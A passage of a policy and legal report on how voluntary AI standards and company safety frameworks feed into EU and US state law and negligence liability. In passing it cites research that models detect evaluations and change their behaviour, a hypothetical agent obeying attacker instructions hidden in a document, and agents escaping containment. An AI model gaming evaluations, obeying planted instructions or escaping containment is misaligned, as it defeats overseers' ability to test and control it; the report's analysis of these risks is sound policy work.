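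For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it applies the relevant standards. A provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it applies the standards in full. If it does not, or if no standard exists, it must go to an outside assessor, called a notified body. Biometrics companies therefore have a strong interest in seeing the standards finished.

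Unlike the standard, Article 12 is legally binding, but the practical difference may be small. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts, argues that the legal weight of harmonised standards often makes them mandatory in practice. This is most plausible for small companies, which can rarely afford to design and defend an alternative.

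### The American method

Incorporation by reference makes a standard binding more directly. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House. OMB's Circular A-119, which explains how to apply the policy, describes a consensus body as one with an open and balanced process and a right of appeal. It also advises agencies to consider whether the people affected can obtain the standard's text.

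The agency first needs a statute that allows it to regulate the subject. It then proposes a rule that cites a particular edition of the standard, takes public comments, obtains the approval of the Office of the Federal Register and issues the final rule. The cited text then has the same legal force as if the agency had printed it in full in the rule. If the standards body publishes a new edition, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its rule.

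The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, has incorporated a high chair standard from ASTM, a private standards organisation, into its rules, so a manufacturer can't lawfully sell a high chair that fails it. Under the EU method, the manufacturer could try to prove that a different design was just as safe. Some American rules allow such alternatives too, but only because the agencies that wrote them chose to.

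The American method looks more favourable to spillover from standards to binding rules, because the standard usually exists before the rule and the rule plainly reuses it. But the 1995 Act affects only how agencies regulate. It does not give them a reason or the power to regulate, so even an excellent AI standard could remain voluntary indefinitely.

American organisations currently rely on NIST's voluntary AI frameworks and face a patchwork of state laws, as there is no federal AI law that applies across sectors, according to White (2026, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*). Agencies that already regulate particular products could incorporate AI standards into their own rules, but a general duty on AI developers would require Congress to act first.

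### The missed deadline and the Omnibus

The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. On 30 October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up the work, according to Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. A small group would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could be published without the usual formal vote.

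The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, arguing from the industry side, accused the two bodies of abandoning consensus under pressure from the Commission and handing the work to a smaller, less accountable group. It also reported that the international AI committee had paused its parallel work with the Europeans. Supporters of the new procedure thought it was needed to bring the standards into line with the Act.

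The worst of these fears have not come true for logging. The following June, Smith described the two logging standards as the clearest example of European and international committees dividing the work. The complaint about accountability is harder to dismiss, because the second vote gives national bodies a chance to reject changes made after the enquiry.

The faster procedure has produced few results. CEN-CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, about eight months after circulating the draft, according to its *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 projects at JTC 21 in November 2025, 31 of them meant to become harmonised standards, but a year later only one had been cited in the Official Journal.

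By then the EU had changed the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), duties for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

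The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have tied the start of the duties to a finding that standards or other support were ready, with those same dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The duties will therefore apply in December 2027 even if JTC 21 has not finished the standards, unless the EU amends the law again.

### How far the missing standards explain the delay

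Lawmakers created the duty to keep logs before either logging standard was finished, and Annex Z exists to match the standard to the text they had already written. This order of events rules out the simplest account of spillover here, in which a technical standard matures and lawmakers then make it binding. Voluntary work may still have influenced the Act earlier. Gornet traces some of the Act's content to an expert group the Commission set up to write ethics guidelines for AI. If she is right, the group's work would be a better candidate for spillover than anything JTC 21 has produced.

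The delay shows a different kind of dependence, in which legislators can create a duty without technical standards but may be reluctant to enforce it without them. In the Omnibus's recitals, legislators give the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) calls the reasons "operational rather than political". The recitals are useful evidence, but legislators who wanted a delay for other reasons could also have cited the late standards.

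A lack of harmonised standards doesn't always delay AI law. Other parts of the same Act took effect without them. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, although the Commission supported the general-purpose duties with a Code of Practice.

Standards probably matter more for high-risk systems because many more companies have to comply, and each must assess its product before selling it. White reports that some European organisations argued they could not comply effectively without the standards they had been promised. A ban on social scoring also needs interpretation, but a company can obey it by staying well away from the practice, while a company selling recruitment software has no equally simple way to be sure that its logs are good enough.

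Article 41 makes the legislators' explanation less convincing. It lets the Commission write common specifications when standards miss their deadline, yet the EU moved the dates instead. There were practical reasons for this, since the Commission would have faced the same technical problems as JTC 21 with far fewer people, and might have undercut a committee whose help it still needed. But because the EU had this fallback, late standards did not force it to postpone the law, though they made postponement easier to justify and probably much more likely.

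This gives standards committees influence over the timing of a law as well as its content. Companies that want a later start have a reason to send experts who argue over every clause. Just Security notes that industry participants also benefit from loose specifications. Neither incentive proves that anyone stalled the work. More ordinary explanations for the delay are that JTC 21 is unusually large, the Commission made its request before the Act was final, and the methods are immature. Bisconti and Galisai explain that the same model can give different outputs from the same input, so a test must define acceptable variation before two laboratories can agree on the result.

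Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, left central terms such as "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations. Critics objected that they could not judge a bill whose rules did not exist yet, and according to Just Security, this killed it. The immediate cause was the suspension of Parliament in January 2025, which ended all pending government bills, so the missing rules are at most part of the explanation. Still, the bill had been before Parliament for two and a half years, and more developed standards might have helped it pass before the suspension.

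The Canadian case lends some support to the premise that technical work gives lawmakers something they need, but the European case suggests that they can pass a law before they discover that need. December 2027 will be a better test. If standards are still missing then and the EU lets the duties apply anyway, the lack of standards was probably less of an obstacle in 2026 than the recitals suggest.

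### Private bodies and questions of rights

Critics of the European method object that it lets private organisations make decisions that belong to elected politicians. Unlike a standard for a lift, which deals mostly with cables and brakes, a standard on bias in AI has to address how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Hennessy and Mügge regard this as an ethical question beyond the expertise of standards bodies. Gornet found that large companies can send teams of experts to JTC 21, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money to attend.

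The EU has tried to limit the problem. Since 2022, only national standards bodies may take decisions on standards the Commission has requested, which prevents multinational companies from voting on them directly. The Commission funds some civil society participation and says it has followed the AI work much more closely than usual. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the opposite complaint about this closer involvement, that politics is corrupting a technical process. Hennessy and Mügge, whose evidence includes ten off-the-record interviews, also warn that such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standards.

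The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has dealt with parts of the objection in two judgments. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a youth centre in Dublin that cracked because the stone beneath its floors swelled. The builder sued its supplier, and the dispute turned partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. It reached this view partly because the Commission had initiated and supervised the standard's development. It also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was fit to sell under the contract.

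If harmonised standards are part of the law, people have a strong claim to read them. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

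The ruling concerned requests to the Commission for documents, and did not abolish copyright in standards or stop their sale. The German standards body DIN sells the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80 (DIN, 2026). In a similar American case, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that agencies had incorporated into law, because its non-commercial copying was fair use.

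The European judgments in James Elliott and Public.Resource.Org do not change who writes the standards. James Elliott lets judges interpret a standard after its adoption, and Public.Resource.Org helps the public to read it. The drafting remains largely confidential, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about it (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

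Defenders of the system reply that nobody can check conformity without detailed specifications. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a legal duty to manage risk remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks, documents and tests. Otherwise each provider would invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would have little basis for comparing them. According to Just Security, courts may then measure a provider against its own documents because nothing else is available. For anyone worried about private power, this is arguably worse than leaving standards to a committee, which at least includes some of the provider's critics and competitors.

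The reply is convincing about the need for detail, but it doesn't show that private bodies have to supply it. In 1978, American agencies wrote guidelines for judging whether hiring tests discriminate. Under their best-known rule of thumb, a test deserves scrutiny if one group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Public officials chose that threshold, and anyone can read the guidelines for free. But specifications written by public bodies can still fall behind technology. The agencies wrote these guidelines for paper tests, and according to Just Security, neither Congress nor the responsible agency has produced an equivalent for machine learning.

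The reply also assumes that the standards will be detailed. Gornet found that standards bodies avoid hard value choices by staying general, and she warned that the planned "trustworthiness framework", which includes prEN 18229-1, might largely repeat the law and existing ethics principles. White reported that Luis Aranda, an OECD economist, told a standards conference that standards describe good practice but give no method for measuring it. A vague standard would give providers a presumption of conformity without giving assessors much to check.

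The objection is much stronger for requirements on bias than for those on logging. Logging raises some questions of rights, such as how much personal data to keep, but engineers can settle most of it. Article 41 already allows the Commission to step in if a standard deals inadequately with fundamental rights, so it could leave logging to JTC 21 and set the limits on bias itself. A public body would then make the most political choices, though the Commission would have to defend a specific figure for how much bias is acceptable.

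## Company safety frameworks written into statute

For the most capable models, technical documents came before legal duties, whereas the EU imposed duties on high-risk AI systems before the standards for meeting them existed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and by July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws requiring large developers to have one. This is probably the strongest evidence for spillover in AI policy so far. But the state laws let each company write most of its own framework, so a company might be able to loosen its legal duty by editing it.

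### From voluntary policies to state law

Anthropic called its framework a responsible scaling policy. The company promises to add stronger safeguards before going further if tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with making a biological weapon. One example is tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which would let a thief run a copy. OpenAI published a version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Nobody outside the companies had clear power to enforce these promises.

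That same May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish such frameworks by February 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine texts by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the eventual number of signatories at 20 and counts the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and its Safety and Security chapter requires a safety framework, evaluations before release and a report on each model (Christoph 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*). Companies may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

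Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the security of model weights. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from using models inside the company.

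New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 has much the same definitions, thresholds and structure as the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, which starts in January 2028 according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

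| Text | Companies covered | What they must write and test | What they must publish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling policies (from 2023) | Any that choose to write one | Whatever they choose | The policy, by choice | None |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Signatories | A framework with risk thresholds, and risk assessments | The framework, minus sensitive details | None |
| EU Code, safety chapter (July 2025) | Signatories with systemic-risk models | A framework, evaluations, a report on each model, and outside evaluation with some exceptions | Summaries where needed, with fuller versions for the Commission | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
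| SB 53 (September 2025) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | A framework, and the tests it promises | The framework, and a report with each new model | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Mainly the same large developers | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
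| SB 315 (July 2026) | Mainly the same large developers | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly audit | Much the same as SB 53, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million.

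### The capability threshold

A capability threshold is the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The thresholds that developers set for their own models are distinctive enough to trace from company frameworks into statutes. Terms such as "risk assessment" are so common in regulation that finding them in a statute would be little evidence of borrowing.

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels. A model reached the third level if, for example, it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines or textbooks did. Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not get the safeguards for a level ready in time. In May 2025, before any state law required such a threshold, it applied the third level's protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

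In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to define the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point. Under the EU Code, signatories define "systemic risk tiers", mainly by capability, and are expected to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", which fits Anthropic's levels well. But the law does not include the promise to stop. The company must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the law does not forbid it to deploy the model if they are inadequate.

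The version of New York's act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's, banning the release of models that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments later removed that ban and brought the act into line with California's. Both states thus adopted the companies' method of identifying dangerous models, but not the companies' most demanding promise, which was to withhold models that pose too much risk.

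### How the California report became a bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, after Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047. The first version of SB 53 protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster, but it did not require safety frameworks.

Newsom had meanwhile asked a working group of academics and policy experts to advise on regulating frontier models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group released on 17 June, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would still design their own safety practices, but they would have to disclose more about them, and outsiders would be better able to check them. The report drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, where companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. It did not endorse a particular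 bill.

Wiener announced his amendments three weeks later. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group's recommendations. It also cites the Seoul commitments and says that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. An analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) also describes the bill as an attempt to implement the working group's report. It names SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act as further inspirations.

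The report had favoured evaluation by third parties, and for a time the bill required independent audits from 2030. By September, the sponsors had dropped this requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The committee attributes these changes to "opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill.

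The working group had also warned against relying on one fixed measure to decide which models a law covers. The final bill uses training compute and revenue, and the state's technology department can only recommend that the Legislature change these criteria.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. It also warned that, without such a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill.

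### Did the frameworks cause the laws?

SB 53 passes the tests of reuse and reliance more clearly than any other case so far. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledges that major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but argues that mandatory reporting is necessary because not every developer's disclosures are consistent or sufficient. A gap in voluntary practice thus became an official reason for a binding rule, as Malhotra and colleagues' finding on industry-wide participation would suggest.

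The Commission published the final EU Code on 10 July 2025, the day after Wiener announced his amendments, so only drafts of the Code could have influenced them. CSIS attributes the similarities between the texts to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on several texts at once. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of a working group on the EU Code. On this account, technical ideas reached the texts through people as well as through published documents.

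It is harder to say what would have happened without the frameworks. California's Legislature passed SB 1047 before the working group existed, so legislators already wanted a law before its report, but they still needed Newsom's signature. CSIS finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. The frameworks and the report probably made it easier to write a bill that Newsom would sign, though this record does not show that the report was decisive.

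The same frameworks may also have limited what the states required. Once legislators could present a bill as codifying existing practice, a stricter bill looked harder to justify. If so, voluntary work led to both spillover and displacement, because it helped a modest law pass and weakened the case for a demanding one. Newsom's veto and the lobbying against SB 1047 would also explain the modest result, and the record doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

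Published frameworks are clearly not enough by themselves to produce binding rules. Governments everywhere could read them, but of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU made evaluation a legal duty for developers. New York and Illinois are not two more independent cases. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls California's law a model for the Illinois one, and Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois built on both earlier laws to create a state-led national standard.

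The audit requirement is a better test of whether lawmakers wait for technical capacity. In an earlier analysis, the same California committee said audits would start only in 2030 to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. But the committee later gave opposition, not a shortage of auditors, as the reason for removing the requirement, and Illinois has since chosen to start audits in 2028. Technical capacity seems to have affected the timetable more than the decision to require audits.

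### When a company rewrites its framework

Critics can object that a law of this kind mostly requires a company to follow rules it wrote for itself. The California committee acknowledged that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company could set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them, or lower its safeguards when they become inconvenient.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. Earlier versions had promised a pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

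SB 53 gave California no power to prevent this. A large developer that materially changes the safety framework the law requires must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need approval. The law also had not required developers to promise to pause.

The revision may not have changed Anthropic's legal duties. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate framework to comply with it and kept its scaling policy as a voluntary document. California's attorney general could argue that the scaling policy also meets the statute's broad definition of a framework. Unless that argument succeeds, a company can keep its more ambitious promises in a document the state cannot enforce.

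The 30-day period may create another gap. On a literal reading, a company could raise a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that the old threshold would have held back, and publish the change weeks later. The company would find it difficult to hide this completely, because the report accompanying the model must summarise the steps it took under its framework.

The objection is weaker in Europe. A signatory of the EU Code can also rewrite its framework, but it must send the new version to the Commission's AI Office. More importantly, the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies whatever the framework contains. Christoph notes that the AI Office could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026.

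### What publication, audits and penalties add

Defenders of the state laws can reply that a company must keep publishing a framework and must follow it until the company changes it. Before 2026, no law specifically prohibited a developer from quietly ignoring its own framework. California can now penalize a developer for doing so.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban could cover claims made outside the developer's safety framework, such as those in a voluntary scaling policy. For example, Anthropic could be penalized for falsely claiming to keep a promise to pause, even though it is free to drop the promise.

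The state still has to discover a breach before it can enforce the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the text of SB 53 supports this objection.

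Illinois's audits address that problem. According to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's Landmark AI Safety Law to Address Catastrophic Risks*, auditors will assess compliance with the law each year and companies will publish redacted reports. Auditors must have suitable expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

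But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework does not have to judge whether the framework was any good. If a company promises to test for bioweapons risk every three months and skips a test, an audit should catch this. If the company first changes the promise to once a year, the same audit may find nothing wrong. Audits therefore address the complaint about verification much better than the complaint about companies rewriting their frameworks.

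California has since started to regulate AI auditors. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, alongside SB 813, which creates a voluntary tier of state-approved verifiers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their records for at least ten years. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, so California has no general audit requirement. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to speed up parts of the scheme.

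Even a well-run audit depends on the quality of its tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adds that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Disclosing the full results of a misleading test would not correct it.

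Supporters see the laws as a way to learn what stricter rules should contain. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53's first year, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), similarly presents the law as a response to two risks: acting early may entrench bad policy, and waiting may leave the public exposed. On this view, disclosure would produce the evidence for later decisions.

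The study credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws, but its summary does not claim that the law has made developers safer. According to the study, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be, more than ten months after the law took effect. This lends some weight to the objection, since a vague framework is easy to comply with. The study's writers are well informed but not detached. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also co-wrote the working group's report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead that group, has since joined Anthropic.

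California may be moving towards firmer requirements. On 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations for legislation that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). A statutory minimum for thresholds or safeguards would stop a company from editing its framework to lower its duty below that level. If such a law passes, its drafting record should help show whether legislators relied on SB 53 disclosures or reacted mainly to the year's break-ins by AI agents.

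## Standards and test results in liability law

A company that ignores a voluntary standard breaks no law, but it may have to pay damages if someone gets hurt, because a court can use the standard to judge whether the company was negligent. Some legislatures have passed or considered laws on how much weight courts should give a standard, and several of these would protect developers more than the people they might injure.

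### How a standard enters a negligence case

Someone who sues for negligence in the United States has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Duty means the defendant owed the injured person reasonable care. Courts usually find a duty when a company's conduct creates a risk of physical injury, but they are more hesitant when the loss is purely financial or when a criminal misused the product. Breach means the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care. The plaintiff must then show that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large the harm was.

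A technical standard mostly affects whether the developer is found to have breached its duty of care. The plaintiff's expert can tell the jury what the standard recommends and which recommendations the developer did not follow. The developer can answer that few in the industry follow the standard, or that it did something equally good. The developer's own published commitments may also count against it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) challenges the common assumption that voluntary commitments are unenforceable, and argues that the most capable models justify wider duties of care.

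American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather forecast that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but the federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

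*The T.J. Hooper* matters for AI because only a few companies build frontier models, so their shared practices are the industry's custom. If they could define reasonable care by agreeing to skip an awkward test, negligence law would do little to restrain them. Under the ruling, a court may find all of them careless for skipping it. But a plaintiff has an easier case if one developer skipped a test that its rivals ran.

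### Working out whether a test was worth running

Hand offered a way to judge omitted precautions in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Let *B* be the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages computer systems for power companies. A published test checks whether the agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Running the test would cost $2 million, including the cost of delaying the release. If the developer skips the test, there is a 1% chance that an attack of this kind will cause $500 million of damage and injuries. The expected harm of $5 million is more than the cost of the test, so skipping it is negligent under the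 simple formula.

That calculation assumes the test would always prevent the harm. If it catches the flaw 60% of the time, and the developer can then fix the flaw at almost no cost, the test prevents $3 million of expected harm and is still worth running. At a 30% detection rate it prevents only $1.5 million, and skipping it looks reasonable. The break-even rate is 40%. If a public body then releases free software that cuts the cost of the test to $500,000, the break-even rate falls to 10%. Technical work can therefore make skipping a test negligent by improving the test or by making it cheaper.

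The plaintiff also has to prove causation, usually on the balance of probabilities. A test that catches the flaw 45% of the time is worth $2.25 million, so a careful developer would run it. But the test would probably have missed the flaw, so on these figures alone the plaintiff loses. Failing to run a weak evaluation can therefore be careless even when the plaintiff can't prove that it caused the accident.

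Juries usually hear about reasonable care rather than formulas, and nobody will know *P* this precisely. If the chance of harm were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $500,000, and a $2 million test would fail Hand's comparison even with perfect detection. Much of a real case would therefore be a dispute between experts over the probability, and evaluation results would be among their few relevant data.

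### What a published test makes foreseeable

Courts judge a company by what it knew or should have known when it acted. Before anyone publishes a way to detect a hazard, a developer can plausibly say that nobody in the field expected the accident. That is much harder to argue after publication, because developers can then learn that the hazard exists and how to look for it, and the plaintiff's expert can cite the publication date as the point from which they should have known. This applies even to a developer that never read the paper, if a reasonably careful competitor would have read it.

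UK AISI's July 2026 disclosure of agents acting against real systems could help plaintiffs show that similar harm was foreseeable. A company that released a similar agent in 2027 without testing its containment would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an escape. The disclosure would help less if the agent failed in a quite different way, because the plaintiff must show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

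A developer's own test results are even better evidence for a plaintiff. If the developer found the flaw and released the model unchanged, it can't claim ignorance. This may discourage testing, since a company that never tests has no damaging results for a plaintiff to use in court. American evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, but they don't exclude tests done before it. A public standard that calls for testing partly corrects the incentive, because failing to test then becomes evidence of negligence too.

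Plaintiffs still need to obtain the results. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter AI rules, complains in its model product liability bill (2026) that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the evaluation results and design choices that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. Plaintiffs can demand such documents once a lawsuit has begun, but they first need enough evidence to avoid dismissal.

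These questions can reach court through lawsuits over chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about the app's design go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial decided which tests a careful developer would have run. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and alleged that it had cut short safety testing of its GPT-4o model to release it sooner. That allegation makes the adequacy of evaluations part of a negligence claim. The Florida decision did not make an AI standard the measure of reasonable care, and the Raine complaint could not, because it contains allegations rather than rulings.

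### Defences in Texas and Colorado

Some US states have given NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework a legal role. The framework describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks, but it does not set a pass mark for models. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a few uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging self-harm. A company is not liable under the law if, for example, it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

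Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. It offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation and also followed NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The legislature later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026.

Both laws put a NIST document into a statute, so they easily meet the test of reuse. But neither made the framework compulsory, and both reserved enforcement for the state's attorney general. These defences therefore don't apply when a person sues a developer for an injury under ordinary negligence law. The developer can still tell the jury that it followed NIST's advice, as it could before these laws.

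Legislators have a reasonable case for such defences, which reward companies for searching for their own mistakes and so partly offset the fear of creating damaging evidence. Colorado's version did this better than a simple exemption for any company that adopts a framework, because it also required the company to correct the violation. Even so, a company can follow a risk management process carefully and still accept too much risk.

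### How SB 813 lost its shield

California considered a much stronger defence. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. The bill originally would have let the attorney general approve private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", to certify AI models. Under what the law firm Pillsbury described as a "certification shield", a certified developer would have had an affirmative defence, which the defendant must raise and prove, against certain civil claims.

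In the power company example, the first version of SB 813 might have protected the developer even if the certifier's tests missed a dangerous flaw. The injured people would have had to bear the $500 million loss or recover it from someone else, such as the power company. Supporters could argue that more developers would accept outside scrutiny in return for this protection, and that the scrutiny would make accidents rarer. The effect on accidents would have depended on how good the certifiers were, and developers would have had an incentive to choose the least demanding one.

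By January 2026 the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards, and its private certifiers had become "independent verification organizations". In its analysis for *SB 813* (2026), the Office of Senate Floor Analyses names the bill's source as Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model of oversight. The version that Newsom signed in September 2026 dropped the commission and gave the work to an existing state agency, which has until January 2028 to set criteria for the verifiers.

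The signed text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not make certification a shield against liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The chapter also creates no liability solely for failing to meet one of its standards.

| Law | What the company must show | What it gains | Effect on a private injury claim |
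|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, in force since January 2026 | It found the violation itself, for example by internal review while following a recognised framework | Protection from state penalties under the AI law | None |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | It found and corrected the violation, and followed a recognised framework | A defence against the attorney general | None |
| SB 813, as first proposed | An approved private body certified its system | An affirmative defence | Could defeat certain claims |
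| SB 813, as signed | An audit took place under an identified standard | Relevant evidence | Helps to decide the claim, without settling it |

The new evidence clause probably changes little, since a court could already have considered an audit when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. The clause makes it harder to argue that an audit is irrelevant, and it prevents a developer from claiming that an audit makes it immune from liability. An audit could also hurt a developer that was warned about hidden instructions and did nothing, because the report would be evidence that the developer knew about them.

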